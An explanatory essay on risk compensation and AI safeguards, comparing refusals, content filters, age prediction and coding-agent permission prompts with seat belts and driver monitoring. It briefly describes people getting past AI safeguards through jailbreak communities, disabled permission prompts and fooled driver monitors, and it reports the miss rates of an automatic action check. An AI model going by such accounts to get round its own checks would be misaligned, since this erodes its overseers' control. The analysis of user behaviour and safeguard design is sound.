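# How users react to AI safeguards they dislike: risk compensation, circumvention and safeguard design

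## What counts as compensating for an AI safeguard?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when one feels better protected. The idea comes mostly from research on road safety, where the economist Sam Peltzman and the psychologist Gerald Wilde developed its best-known versions. The standard example is a driver who buckles a seat belt and then drives a little faster. Hedlund's review lecture *Risky Business* (2000) describes it as the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The safety measure then achieves less than its designers hoped, or nothing if people use up all the added safety.

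AI products now have many safeguards, meaning features that block, filter, warn about, slow or monitor a use to prevent harm. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) likens language models to automobiles, which became safe only once they had seat belts, airbags and trained drivers. If the comparison holds, the old worry that seat belts encourage riskier driving should apply to AI too, and people with a safer chatbot will do more dangerous things with it. Whether it does apply depends on the kind of safeguard, and many of the ones that AI users complain about are not much like seat belts.

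### The safeguards that users meet

The simplest safeguard is a refusal, as when a man asks a chatbot how to get into his ex-wife's email account and it declines. Refusals come in degrees. *SAGE* (2026), a design for layered safeguards, puts a limited but safe answer between the normal answer and the refusal, and its refusals redirect the user. The man might get no help with the break-in but still learn how to recover his own account.

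A content filter is usually a separate program outside the model that reads the request or the answer and blocks what it classes as harmful. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such filters as part of a layer of external mechanisms that constrain a model without retraining it. Suppose a woman recovering from breast surgery asks an image generator for a drawing of the scar and gets a notice about the content policy. The filter has wrongly blocked a harmless request, and filters can also let harmful material through. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents such a filter, acknowledges both risks and adds that the filter may treat people unfairly when their language or context differs from the training data.

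Warnings and disclaimers don't block anything. Examples include a note under a chat window that the AI may make mistakes, and a recommendation to see a doctor at the end of an answer about a rash.

Age checks change the product according to who seems to be using it. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, its hours of activity and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that accounts that look young get a stricter version, which limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and depictions of self-harm. The company defaults to this version when it is unsure. An adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager can regain full access with a selfie. Routing applies the same idea to a single conversation. When someone who has been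 asking for recipes starts to write about despair, the product may pass the conversation to a stricter model.

Coding agents, which write and run code on the user's own machine, use permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent originally required users to approve every file change and command by default. A developer renaming something across a project might have to click "approve" a dozen times. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an automatic check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

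Attention monitoring comes with driver assistance, where the car steers and brakes but the driver remains responsible. A driver who looks down at a phone gets increasingly insistent warnings. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes escalating alerts and a cabin camera that monitors attentiveness. *Partial automation safeguards*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, requires more for a good rating. A system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and must stop the car if the driver ignores the warnings. Of the fourteen systems rated under the institute's 2024 protocol, none earned a good rating and eleven were rated poor.

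### Five reactions in one user

People often mean several different things when they say that users "compensate" for safeguards. Ruth, an imaginary programmer, maintains websites for small shops and works with a coding agent all day.

Ruth reads every permission prompt in her first week, but by her third she approves them without looking. This is habituation, which means she has stopped noticing or weighing a warning because it appears so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue". Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone is weak evidence of habituation because most of the commands are harmless. Better evidence comes from an experiment, commissioned by Anthropic, that replaced an ordinary prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. Paid testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about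 5% after fifty or more prompts. Ruth can become habituated in this way without feeling any safer.

Then the clicking annoys her enough that she turns the prompts off. That is circumvention, which means defeating, disabling or evading a safeguard while continuing to use the product. It can take ingenuity, as in the online communities that trade jailbreaks (inputs meant to make a model produce what its safeguards should block), or only a change to one setting. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts bypassed. Some of those sessions may well run inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a mistake does little damage, so the figure is an upper bound on reckless use.

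One afternoon the agent deletes a folder that Ruth needed, and she switches to the automatic check. Now she feels safer, so she starts running four agents at once and lets one of them work on a client's live shop, which she would never have allowed before. Only this change is risk compensation. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of distance-keeping during the COVID-19 pandemic, defines risk compensation as two behaviours with opposite effects on the chance of harm, where the protective one induces the risky one. Ruth's case fits this definition well, but running four agents would not qualify if the check had not led her to do it.

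Something like this does seem to happen. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when necessary. This is a single example from a vendor's publicity, and his behaviour may be sensible. In the commissioned experiment, the testers let through about 86% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check missed 11%, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out. On those figures, Ruth would have to give her agents nearly eight times as much work before the same number of dangerous commands got past. Users can therefore compensate for a safeguard and still keep part of its benefit. However, the testers were not guarding their own code, and a careful owner would presumably catch more, which would shrink the margin.

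Next, a client asks Ruth to find out whether the shop's login page is easy to break into, and the agent refuses to help. She downloads and uses an open-weight model instead, whose parameters anyone can run and alter outside the developer's control. This is displacement, because the agent's refusal stayed in place and the activity moved to a tool with a weaker safeguard or none.

Finally, Ruth complains. She posts about the refusal, cancels her subscription and joins other customers who want the rule relaxed. Such pressure can remove a safeguard for everybody, including people who never minded it, as it did in 1974 when Congress ended an American rule that kept new cars from starting until the front-seat occupants had buckled up. But a policy change does not by itself prove that users forced it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that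 OpenAI introduced age prediction after announcing that adults would get access to some content it had restricted. The company tightened safeguards for one group while loosening them for another, and user complaints are only one possible reason.

From the outside these reactions can look alike. In September 2026 Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reported on an NBC News investigation that had found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. One owner, who admitted to sleeping while the system drove, explained that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". That sounds like risk compensation, prompted by trust in the automation. Some owners also deceive the monitoring system, which is circumvention. A better camera would make the deception harder and leave the trust exactly where it was. (Videos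 that people chose to post cannot tell anyone how common the habit is.)

A programmer who ignores a safeguard's prompts, or switches them off, faces roughly the same risk as if she had no safeguard. One who compensates can in principle end up in more danger than that. Displacement can also leave her in more danger, if the new product lacks other protections that the old one had.

### Protective and restrictive safeguards

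Protective safeguards, such as a seat belt or a sandbox around a coding agent, reduce the harm to a user who carries on as before. The user can keep all of the extra safety or give up some of it to go faster.

A refusal is a restrictive safeguard, meaning that it stops or hinders something the user wants to do. When the chatbot refuses the man who wanted his ex-wife's email, it does so for someone else's benefit. He was never in danger, so the refusal makes him no safer, and a feeling of safety cannot be the reason if he rewords the request or tries another chatbot. He still wants the email, and he may also feel reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that one feels somebody has taken away.

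Research on risk compensation supports the same conclusion. Lin (2013), a legal scholar writing on climate engineering, draws on Hedlund's review to list four things that affect whether people compensate: how visible the measure is, how much it changes their perception of risk, what motivates them, and how much control they have over the risk. A refusal is as visible as a safeguard can be, but it barely changes the user's perception of personal risk. Studies of whether drivers speed up when wearing seat belts are therefore a reasonable guide to Ruth and her sandbox. They are a poor guide to the man and the email account, for whom the car that would not start is a better precedent.

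Many safeguards both protect and restrict the user. A permission prompt protects Ruth's files and interrupts her work. An attention monitor protects drivers but forbids them to stop paying attention, which the automation makes tempting. The stricter ChatGPT protects a fifteen-year-old, though it may well feel like a restriction, and for an adult whom the age model has mistaken for a minor, it is mostly a restriction. Predicting how people will react to a safeguard requires knowing how it seems to them, whatever its makers intended.

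A restrictive safeguard can also produce compensation indirectly. Someone who believes that a filter catches everything dangerous may treat whatever gets through as approved, and a parent who relies on an age check may stop asking what a child does online. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* raises a similar worry about search engines that check people's queries for signs of illness. Users who assume that a model is monitoring their queries might put off seeing a doctor even when they think they should go. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not measure it.

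### Who bears the harm

Risk compensation is closely related to moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else bears the cost. The textbook example is a homeowner with fire insurance who grows careless about fire. Lin explains that moral hazard assumes two parties whose interests diverge, such as an insurer and a customer, while risk compensation needs only one party. In *Green Moral Hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) prefer the term risk compensation when the same person chooses both the protection and the risky behaviour. Usage varies, however. Wagner and Zizzamia place seat-belt laws nearer to moral hazard because a government provides the protection, whereas Lin treats the same laws as a classic example of risk compensation. The screening paper uses the two terms as synonyms.

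The difference has practical consequences for AI products. If Ruth switches on a sandbox and then takes more risks with her own files, she is compensating. If she takes those risks with her employer's database, or if the vendor has promised to pay for whatever the agent breaks, moral hazard is involved, and it has familiar remedies. Insurers monitor their customers and try to align customers' incentives with their own. Lin reports that injury rates do not necessarily rise with workers' compensation coverage, which researchers credit to premiums that go up for employers with poor safety records. A person who risks only her own property has no such contract to restrain her.

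How to count the loss also depends on who is harmed. A belted driver who speeds up trades some personal safety for time, and if nobody else were on the road, that could count as taking the benefit in another form. But the faster car also endangers pedestrians and cyclists, as Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* points out, and they get none of the time saved. Driver assistance for older people raises the same problem. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, describes a Tesla advertisement in which a 93-year-old woman drives herself to see her family using software that still requires her to watch the road. She gains independence, but if slower reactions make her worse at supervising the software, other road users share the risk.

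Some users seem to distinguish between risks to themselves and risks to others. Kai, the engineer with several agents running, goes back to approving actions one by one when the work affects other teams. Users may not be able to make this distinction with refusals, because the harm that refusals prevent often falls entirely on other people. Unlike a driver, who has a selfish reason to wear a seat belt, the man who wants his ex-wife's email has no selfish reason to accept the refusal unless he fears getting caught.

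Safeguards can shift responsibility as well as harm. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many AI safety measures leave operators and users to perceive and control risk, and so end up "laundering responsibility" for safety. Permission prompts are open to this objection. When Ruth clicks "approve" for the two-hundredth time and the client's shop goes down, the record shows that she consented, although the vendor chose a design that prompted her two hundred times.

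## Why would people take more risk when something becomes safer?

In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that engineers had overestimated how many lives car safety devices would save. They had worked out what a belt or a padded dashboard does in a crash, and assumed that everybody would go on driving as before. But drivers may drive differently in a safer car, and some buyers would have paid for the devices without a law, so their purchases should not count as an effect of the law. In a passage reprinted in the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation*, Peltzman compares the driver's choice between a lower probability of death and more "driving intensity" to the choice between leisure and income.

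### Safety as a price cut

Driving intensity means speed, thrills and anything else a driver can get only by giving up some safety. Later work extended the term to driving home tired or letting a teenager take the car, according to a literature review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Suppose that arriving ten minutes sooner raises a driver's chance of dying by two in a million in an old car without seat belts, and by one in a million in a car with them. People usually buy more of a good when its price falls, and Peltzman expected drivers to respond to the lower risk in the same way, by driving faster.

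In a worked example from LibreTexts, the driver's response cancels all of the added safety. The driver's intensity equals the car's safety level multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts, and the driver's satisfaction equals intensity multiplied by the chance of avoiding an accident. At a safety level of 1, the driver is most satisfied with an accident risk of 50%, which gives an intensity of 0.5. (The example uses an unrealistically high risk to make the graph easy to read.) If the safety level doubles, an engineer who assumes that intensity stays at 0.5 expects the risk to fall to 25%. But the driver gets more satisfaction by doubling the intensity to 1, which brings the risk back to 50%.

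A safer car has two opposing effects on how much risk a driver takes. When driving more intensely adds less risk than before, the driver is tempted to do more of it and accept more risk, which economists call the substitution effect. The income effect works the other way. The safer car makes the driver better off, much as a pay rise would, and people who become richer usually want more safety along with everything else. With different preferences, the income effect could be larger and leave the driver safer, so as LibreTexts concludes, theory alone cannot determine how much people compensate. Peltzman's theory also left the amount open, but he concluded from his statistics that the offset was almost complete.

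The traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, doubted that drivers make this kind of trade at all. People leaving work wait for a slow lift and walk slowly to their cars, and Evans found it implausible that they begin weighing a few seconds against a risk of death once they are driving. A drunk driver at night isn't speeding to get home three minutes earlier. This is a good objection to treating time as the only thing drivers want, but a weaker one to the general idea, because people can respond to incentives without calculating, and Evans himself expected drivers with better brakes to go faster.

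### A target level of risk

Gerald Wilde (1982) made a much stronger claim in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, arguing that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk its members are willing to accept. In this theory, people regulate risk as a thermostat regulates temperature. They keep comparing the risk they perceive with the level they accept, and when they perceive less, they take more risk until the two match. Better brakes would then lower the accident rate only until drivers got used to them.

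In Wilde's theory, people's target level of risk depends on the benefits and drawbacks they expect from risky behaviour and from safe behaviour. Suppose Ruth, the imaginary programmer, is deciding whether to let her coding agent work unattended. Doing so would save her an afternoon, but she could lose a client's files. Checking everything would help her reputation for reliability, but it would take hours of tedious work. According to Wilde, a safeguard that doesn't change these expectations has no lasting effect on how many accidents she has. To change drivers' expectations, Wilde recommended rewarding those who avoid crashes and punishing those who don't.

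Supporters of risk homeostasis often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply and later returned to their old level. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a for-and-against debate by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, includes the argument that drivers were more cautious until they perceived the risks to be lower than they had thought. That seems right, but it only shows that people drive carefully when they are frightened. Once Swedes had learned to drive on the right, their roads were about as dangerous as before, so deaths would have returned to roughly their old level even without homeostasis. A real test needs a change that makes the roads permanently safer. *Risk homeostasis theory*, by Hoyes and colleagues, did report support from a simulator in which people could adjust their behaviour to cancel out a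 change in risk, and they overcompensated on some driving behaviours, but behaviour in a simulator is weak evidence about a national accident rate.

The fall in road death rates is very hard to reconcile with full homeostasis. Evans calculates that American deaths per distance travelled were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's defenders can object that his theory concerns risk per hour on the road, and modern cars cover more miles in an hour. But Evans found that no reasonable conversion from distance to time could account for so large a difference. Deaths per head of population, which should rise when people travel more, also fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012.

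Defenders of the theory can also explain a fall in accidents by saying that the target level of risk fell. *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (Masliah, 2018) reports the road-safety researcher Rune Elvik's objection that if accidents stay constant, the target stayed constant, and if accidents fall, the target must have fallen. On that reasoning, no result could count against the theory. Wilde's theory does allow accident rates to change, and denies only that engineering can change them for long. But without a separate measure of the target, nobody can tell whether a lasting fall in accidents came from engineering or from a lower target.

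A more modest version of risk homeostasis might still be true. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* treats homeostasis as a psychological tendency to keep perceived risk steady. Perceived risk need not match the real chance of harm. Evans allows that drivers on a motorway today may feel about as safe as drivers on a country road did in 1920. If so, perceived risk stayed the same while the real danger fell enormously, and the safety measures worked.

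### Measuring the reaction

Evans disliked the phrase "risk compensation" because it builds in an explanation before anyone has established what happened. He proposed to measure the reaction first, with a single number, the feedback parameter *f*:

actual safety benefit = (1 + *f*) × benefit expected if nobody changes behaviour

Suppose engineers expect a safeguard to prevent 40% of accidents. What users do can then have any of these results:

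| Value of *f* | Effect of users' reactions | Example | Change in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | They enlarge the benefit | 0.25 | 50% fewer |
| 0 | They leave it as it was | 0 | 40% fewer |
| Between −1 and 0 | They offset part of it | −0.5 | 20% fewer |
| −1 | They offset all of it | −1 | No change |
| Below −1 | The safeguard backfires | −1.5 | 20% more |

Evans found traffic examples across the whole range, though some are weak. Steel beams inside car doors belong near 0, because most drivers don't know their cars have them. Evans and Robert Herman found partial offsetting in an experiment where drivers chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an approaching car. A car with stronger acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of margin, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of it.

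Compulsory vehicle inspection may belong at −1, meaning no net effect, because researchers have looked for a safety benefit and not found one, though nobody can prove an effect of exactly zero. Painted pedestrian crossings may have backfired. In a study by Herms, cars hit 177 people at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones over five years. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. At the other end of the table, when the United States lowered its national speed limit to 55 miles per hour in 1974, crash rates also fell on roads where the limit had not changed. So much else changed that year that Evans could not confidently attribute the drop to the new limit.

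Full homeostasis would require a value of −1 nearly everywhere, and the examples vary far too widely for that. However, *f* alone can't explain a disappointing result. If every user of a coding agent switched off a safeguard on the first day, *f* would be −1, the same as if they had kept it on and taken enough extra risk to cancel its benefit. Users who switch it off need a less annoying safeguard, while those who take more risk might need a stricter limit on what the agent can reach.

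### How far to rely on an agent

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a model that shows when extra risk-taking should offset a safety improvement partly, completely or more than completely. The model describes an AI company deciding how capable a system to release, where an accident would be a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The same mathematics applies to Ruth's lower-stakes decision about her coding agent.

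Let *C* be how intensively she uses the agent, which rises when she gives it more jobs or supervises them less. Let *S* be how safe the agent is. Her chance of getting through the month without an accident is exp(−*C*/*S*), which is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*C*/*S*. The chance is 1 if she never uses the agent. It falls as she uses the agent more intensively, and falls more slowly when the agent is safer.

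An accident is worth 0 to her. A month without one is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of not using the agent at all, compared with having an accident. She therefore chooses *C* to maximise

exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A little more use raises the value of a good month by the proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of having one by the proportion 1/*S*. She should stop where these are equal, which gives *C* = *S* − *k*. (If *k* is larger than *S*, she should leave the agent alone.)

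The sign of *k* matters a lot. It is normally positive, because doing the work by hand is better than wrecking a client's shop. It is zero if an accident leaves her no worse off than if she had never used the agent, as with a perfect undo button. It is negative if going without the agent is worse than the accident, for example because she would certainly miss a deadline that matters more than the files.

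The table shows what happens when the agent becomes twice as safe and *S* rises from 2 to 4. The last column gives Evans's *f*, calculated from the chance of an accident.

| Case | Ruth's use, before and after | Chance of no accident, before and after | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | 2, then 4 | 0.37, then 0.37 | −1 |
| *k* = 1 | 1, then 3 | 0.61, then 0.47 | −1.8 |
| *k* = −1 | 3, then 5 | 0.22, then 0.29 | −0.7 |
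| *k* = 0, but *C* cannot exceed 1 | 1, then 1 | 0.61, then 0.78 | 0 |

The ordinary case, with *k* = 1, is the one where the safeguard backfires. Ruth was cautious at first because she had something to lose. Each unit of use is now half as risky, but she uses the agent three times as much, so her total risk goes up.

Her choice makes sense because the extra work benefits her more than the extra accidents harm her, raising her expected payoff from about 1.2 to 1.9. If all the damage falls on her, it's hard to call this a failure of the safeguard. Her clients might call it one if they share the damage but don't benefit from the time saved.

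In the last row, Ruth has only one unit of work to give the agent. Even before the improvement, she would have used it more if she had more work, so fear of accidents wasn't limiting her use. The improvement doesn't change her behaviour, so she keeps all of the benefit.

### Whether anyone was holding back

People respond to added safety by taking more risk only if fear was keeping them from riskier behaviour that they wanted. Trammell compares racing with flying. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, and danger is a large part of what stops him, so better protection should lead him to drive a good deal faster. An airline that flew as recklessly as it liked would save its passengers only a few minutes, so better protection should have little effect on how it flies.

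The same activity can move from one condition to the other. Suppose Ruth has a *k* of 1 and a limit of one unit of work. At a safety level of 1, she doesn't use the agent and has no accidents. At 2, she uses it for everything, and her chance of avoiding an accident drops to 0.61. At 4, she has no more work to give it, and the chance rises to 0.78. Aviation seems to have changed in the same way. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Once flying was routine, further improvements made each flight much safer.

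In the comments on Trammell's model, one reader worried that people would take for granted that compensation applies to AI risk. The reader saw little "meaningful restraint" in the world and thought there might never be any, in which case safety work is simply good. On this view, compensation would become a problem only if fear later led developers to hold back and earlier safety work had reduced that fear. Even then, the reader argued, much of what people call safety work helps everyone agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one overconfident developer presses ahead. Trammell largely agreed about the situation in 2024, but guessed there was a good chance it would change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. He claimed no special knowledge of how strong the effect would be.

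They were discussing companies. Among users, restraint probably varies from task to task. A programmer who already runs her agent with every prompt off can hardly become less careful, so a better automatic check should help her. Kai, the engineer who goes back to approving actions one by one when they affect other teams, is clearly more careful with that work. If a better check led him to stop approving those actions individually, accidents could increase there while falling everywhere else. By the same logic, Trammell advises people who do safety work, other things being equal, to do more to improve the safety of uses that would happen anyway than of uses that people avoid out of fear.

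Some of these results, including the figure of 0.37, are specific to the exponential curve. The textbook driver from earlier is the *k* = 0 case with a straight line in place of the curve, and there the chance of no accident stays at one half. With another curve that Trammell tried, it stays at two thirds. The offset is complete in all three cases because a safer product lets people do more at the same risk.

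Some safeguards don't lead people to take more risk. Suppose that Ruth's backups protect her against the theft of her laptop, which is equally likely however many agents she runs. The backups improve her chance of a good month by the same proportion whatever *C* she chooses, so her best *C* doesn't change and she keeps the whole benefit. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that more use always brings more value, without limit, as the last row of the table shows. Another reader objected that every use of AI is at least slightly dangerous in the formula, when some uses pose no threat of catastrophe. Trammell responded by counting *C* from the highest level that is still riskless, which doesn't change the results.

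The model also assumes that Ruth knows how safe the agent is. If a safeguard makes her believe that *S* has risen from 2 to 4 when it is still 2, then with *k* = 0 she doubles her use, and her chance of avoiding an accident falls from 0.37 to 0.14. This is the worst outcome in the examples, and it doesn't require unusual preferences.

### Four conditions for compensation

A product designer can't look up Ruth's *k*, but can use Hedlund's four conditions, the source of Lin's list, as a rougher guide. The conditions are visibility, effect, motivation and control. As Masliah presents them, compensation is unlikely if any one is missing.

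People have to notice a safety change before they can respond to it. Evans knew of no case in which road users had measurably reacted to a change that was invisible to them. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which don't.

The measure must also have an effect that the user feels. Vrolix's account of Hedlund includes physical effects, such as an uncomfortable helmet or easier braking, as well as changes in attitude and in how risky the activity seems. Motivation is a reason to behave differently, such as being in a hurry, and control is how much freedom the user has to do so. Drivers have plenty of freedom because the police don't rigorously enforce most traffic laws.

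The man who wanted his ex-wife's email seems to meet most of these conditions, although a refusal doesn't make him any safer. The refusal annoys him, he has a strong motive to react, and the chatbot doesn't control the rest of his computer. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to whether he will react, but not to how he will react, which matters more for restrictive safeguards.

Ruth's sandbox, by contrast, meets all four conditions, so some compensation is likely. She set it up herself, so she knows it is there, and it stops her worrying about her files. She charges by the job, which gives her a reason to work faster. She also decides how many agents to run and what they may touch. Two of these conditions would be easy to change. A vendor could build in the sandbox so unobtrusively that she never thought about it, or an employer could fix the number of agents she runs.

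Vrolix, however, cites several studies in which drivers compensated more for measures that prevent crashes than for measures that make injuries less severe. A sandbox is the second kind of measure, because the agent makes as many mistakes as before but they do less damage. In Trammell's model, it lowers *k* instead of raising *S*. If *S* stays at 2 and a perfect sandbox lowers *k* from 1 to 0, Ruth doubles her use and her chance of avoiding an accident falls from 0.61 to 0.37, but the accidents no longer leave her worse off than if she hadn't used the agent.

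Whether real users would react as strongly as that depends on why drivers don't. According to Evans, death in a crash is too remote and abstract to influence everyday driving, whereas a driver feels better brakes on every trip. Ruth sees her coding agent make a mistake every few days, and each time the sandbox contains one, she has more evidence that she can safely be less careful. So although the sandbox protects her as a seat belt does, she may well respond to it as drivers respond to better brakes.

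## Did seat belts make drivers more dangerous?

In the mid to late 1960s the American government began requiring safety devices in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that the country would have about 20% more road deaths a year without them. In a 1975 study, Peltzman looked for this effect in the national statistics and concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths at all.

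### Peltzman's projection

Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules. He worked out how the death rate before regulation had varied with economic conditions, the share of young drivers and other factors, and used that relationship to project deaths for the regulated years. Actual deaths were about the same as projected, whereas they would have been well below the projection if the devices had worked as the engineers expected. Fewer people died inside cars than projected, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. This is what we would expect if drivers in safer cars took more risks, surviving more of their own crashes but hitting more people. Since the extra deaths outside cars roughly equalled the lives saved inside them, Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset nearly the whole benefit. He was more cautious in a monograph later that year,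 *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), where he found the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

The argument depends entirely on the projection, which Joksch and Peltzman (1976) debated in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to predict anything; an equation can fit past data well and still forecast badly. He also found that Peltzman's comparisons between states gave different results from his comparisons over time for some important factors, and that his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents.

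The injury researcher Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman's count of deaths outside cars included motorcyclists, whose deaths would rise if more people rode motorcycles, even if car drivers were as careful as ever. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) adjusted the model for the numbers of cars and motorcycles involved and removed some proxy variables that he thought distorted it. The revised model showed that regulation had reduced deaths.

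A simpler problem with treating the study as evidence about seat belts is that most drivers didn't wear them. The rules required carmakers to install belts, but nobody had to wear one until New York's law, the first in the country, took effect in December 1984. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) puts national belt use at only 19% even around then. Most of the drivers in Peltzman's data therefore can't have become reckless because they were wearing a belt. They would have had to react to the other required devices, such as the steering column, which few drivers ever think about.

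Robertson then avoided projecting from earlier years by comparing cars built before and after the rules that were on the roads at the same time. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. The regulated cars had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also hit somewhat fewer pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, though they should have hit more if their drivers had become careless. Robertson estimated that the standards had prevented some 37,000 deaths in those four years, and a 1984 follow-up, *Automobile safety regulation*, raised the figure to about 45,000. However, the unregulated cars were all older, and people who drive old cars may differ from people who drive new ones. Robertson controlled for vehicle age, but age and regulation were so closely correlated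 that it is hard to be sure he separated their effects.

Economists who re-examined changes over time reached a position between the two. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some compensation but much larger engineering benefits. Peltzman came to think poorly of his original statistics. In an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defended the theory, and said he had never told anyone not to wear a seat belt.

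### People outside the car

Mandatory seat belt laws allowed a much better test. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if pedestrian deaths rise when drivers buckle up, the likely reason is that people are driving differently. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, applied this test to all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Every state except New Hampshire passed a general belt law in that period, at different times and with different enforcement. Primary laws, which let police stop a driver for not wearing a belt, raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, raised it by about 11.

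Cohen and Einav found that seat belt use had no clear effect on deaths outside cars, while it significantly reduced deaths inside them. They based this on changes in belt use produced by seat belt laws, because the timing of those laws depended mostly on politics and the legislative calendar. The result was the same for pedestrians alone, and a smaller set of data on accidents in seventeen states showed no clear effect either. Simpler comparisons gave conflicting results. Places with higher belt use had more deaths outside cars, which seemed to support Peltzman, but people may buckle up because their roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, deaths outside cars were lower when belt use was higher.

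Simple comparisons can also err in the other direction. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) reports that, when wearing a belt was still voluntary, unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway followed the car ahead more closely than belted drivers did. Cautious people had chosen to wear belts, so comparing the two groups would make belts look more effective than they were. A company that compared the accidents of programmers who use a sandbox with those of programmers who don't would run into both problems.

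Some earlier studies had found what Peltzman predicted. Cohen and Einav cite work by Harvey and Durbin on Britain, and by William Evans and John Graham on American states, both showing that deaths outside cars rose significantly after belt laws. The British study compared one country before and after one law, so other changes at the time could have affected the result. The American study had data only for 1984 to 1987, when most of the laws were new or not yet in force.

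On the other side, *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States* (Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan, 1988) found that front-seat deaths fell by 8.7% in the first eight states with belt laws, while deaths in rear seats and outside cars did not change. Many early laws covered only the front seats, so rear passengers shared the driver's risks but gained little protection. If drivers had become noticeably more reckless, rear-seat deaths should have risen.

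*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced Cohen and Einav's results, extended the data to 2019 and used a newer statistical method that lets a law's effect differ between states and change over time. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. Secondary laws had weaker effects, which depended on the method. Occupant deaths showed no unusual trend before a primary law, fell by about 5% in the year it took effect, and were down by almost 9% after four or more years. The benefit grew over time, contrary to Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which predicts that it should fade as drivers get used to their belts.

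Anderson and colleagues found no general rise in deaths outside cars, but their results are more mixed in detail. The table shows the estimated effect of introducing a primary law in a state with no previous belt law, with percentages calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Data and method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| To 1997, deaths per mile | −5% | −2% |
| To 1997, proportional change | −5% | +10% |
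| To 2019, deaths per mile | −9% | −4% |
| To 2019, proportional change | −7% | +8% |
| To 2019, newer method, deaths per mile | −7% | −7% |
| To 2019, newer method, proportional change | −6% | +7% |

Deaths inside cars fall in every row. Deaths outside cars fall slightly when the calculation uses deaths per mile and rise when it uses proportional changes. Chance could easily explain all the figures in the last column except the 10% rise, which is borderline. Cohen and Einav had found a similar rise, of about 9%, and called it a puzzle. They doubted that risk compensation caused it, because the rise disappeared when they used deaths per mile and because belt use itself had no such effect.

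They may be right, but these figures are too imprecise to settle the matter. Only eight states went straight to a primary law. In the proportional calculation, a few extra deaths count as a large increase in a state that had few to begin with. The calculation using deaths per mile also has a wide margin of error, and with data to 2019 it is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about an eighth.

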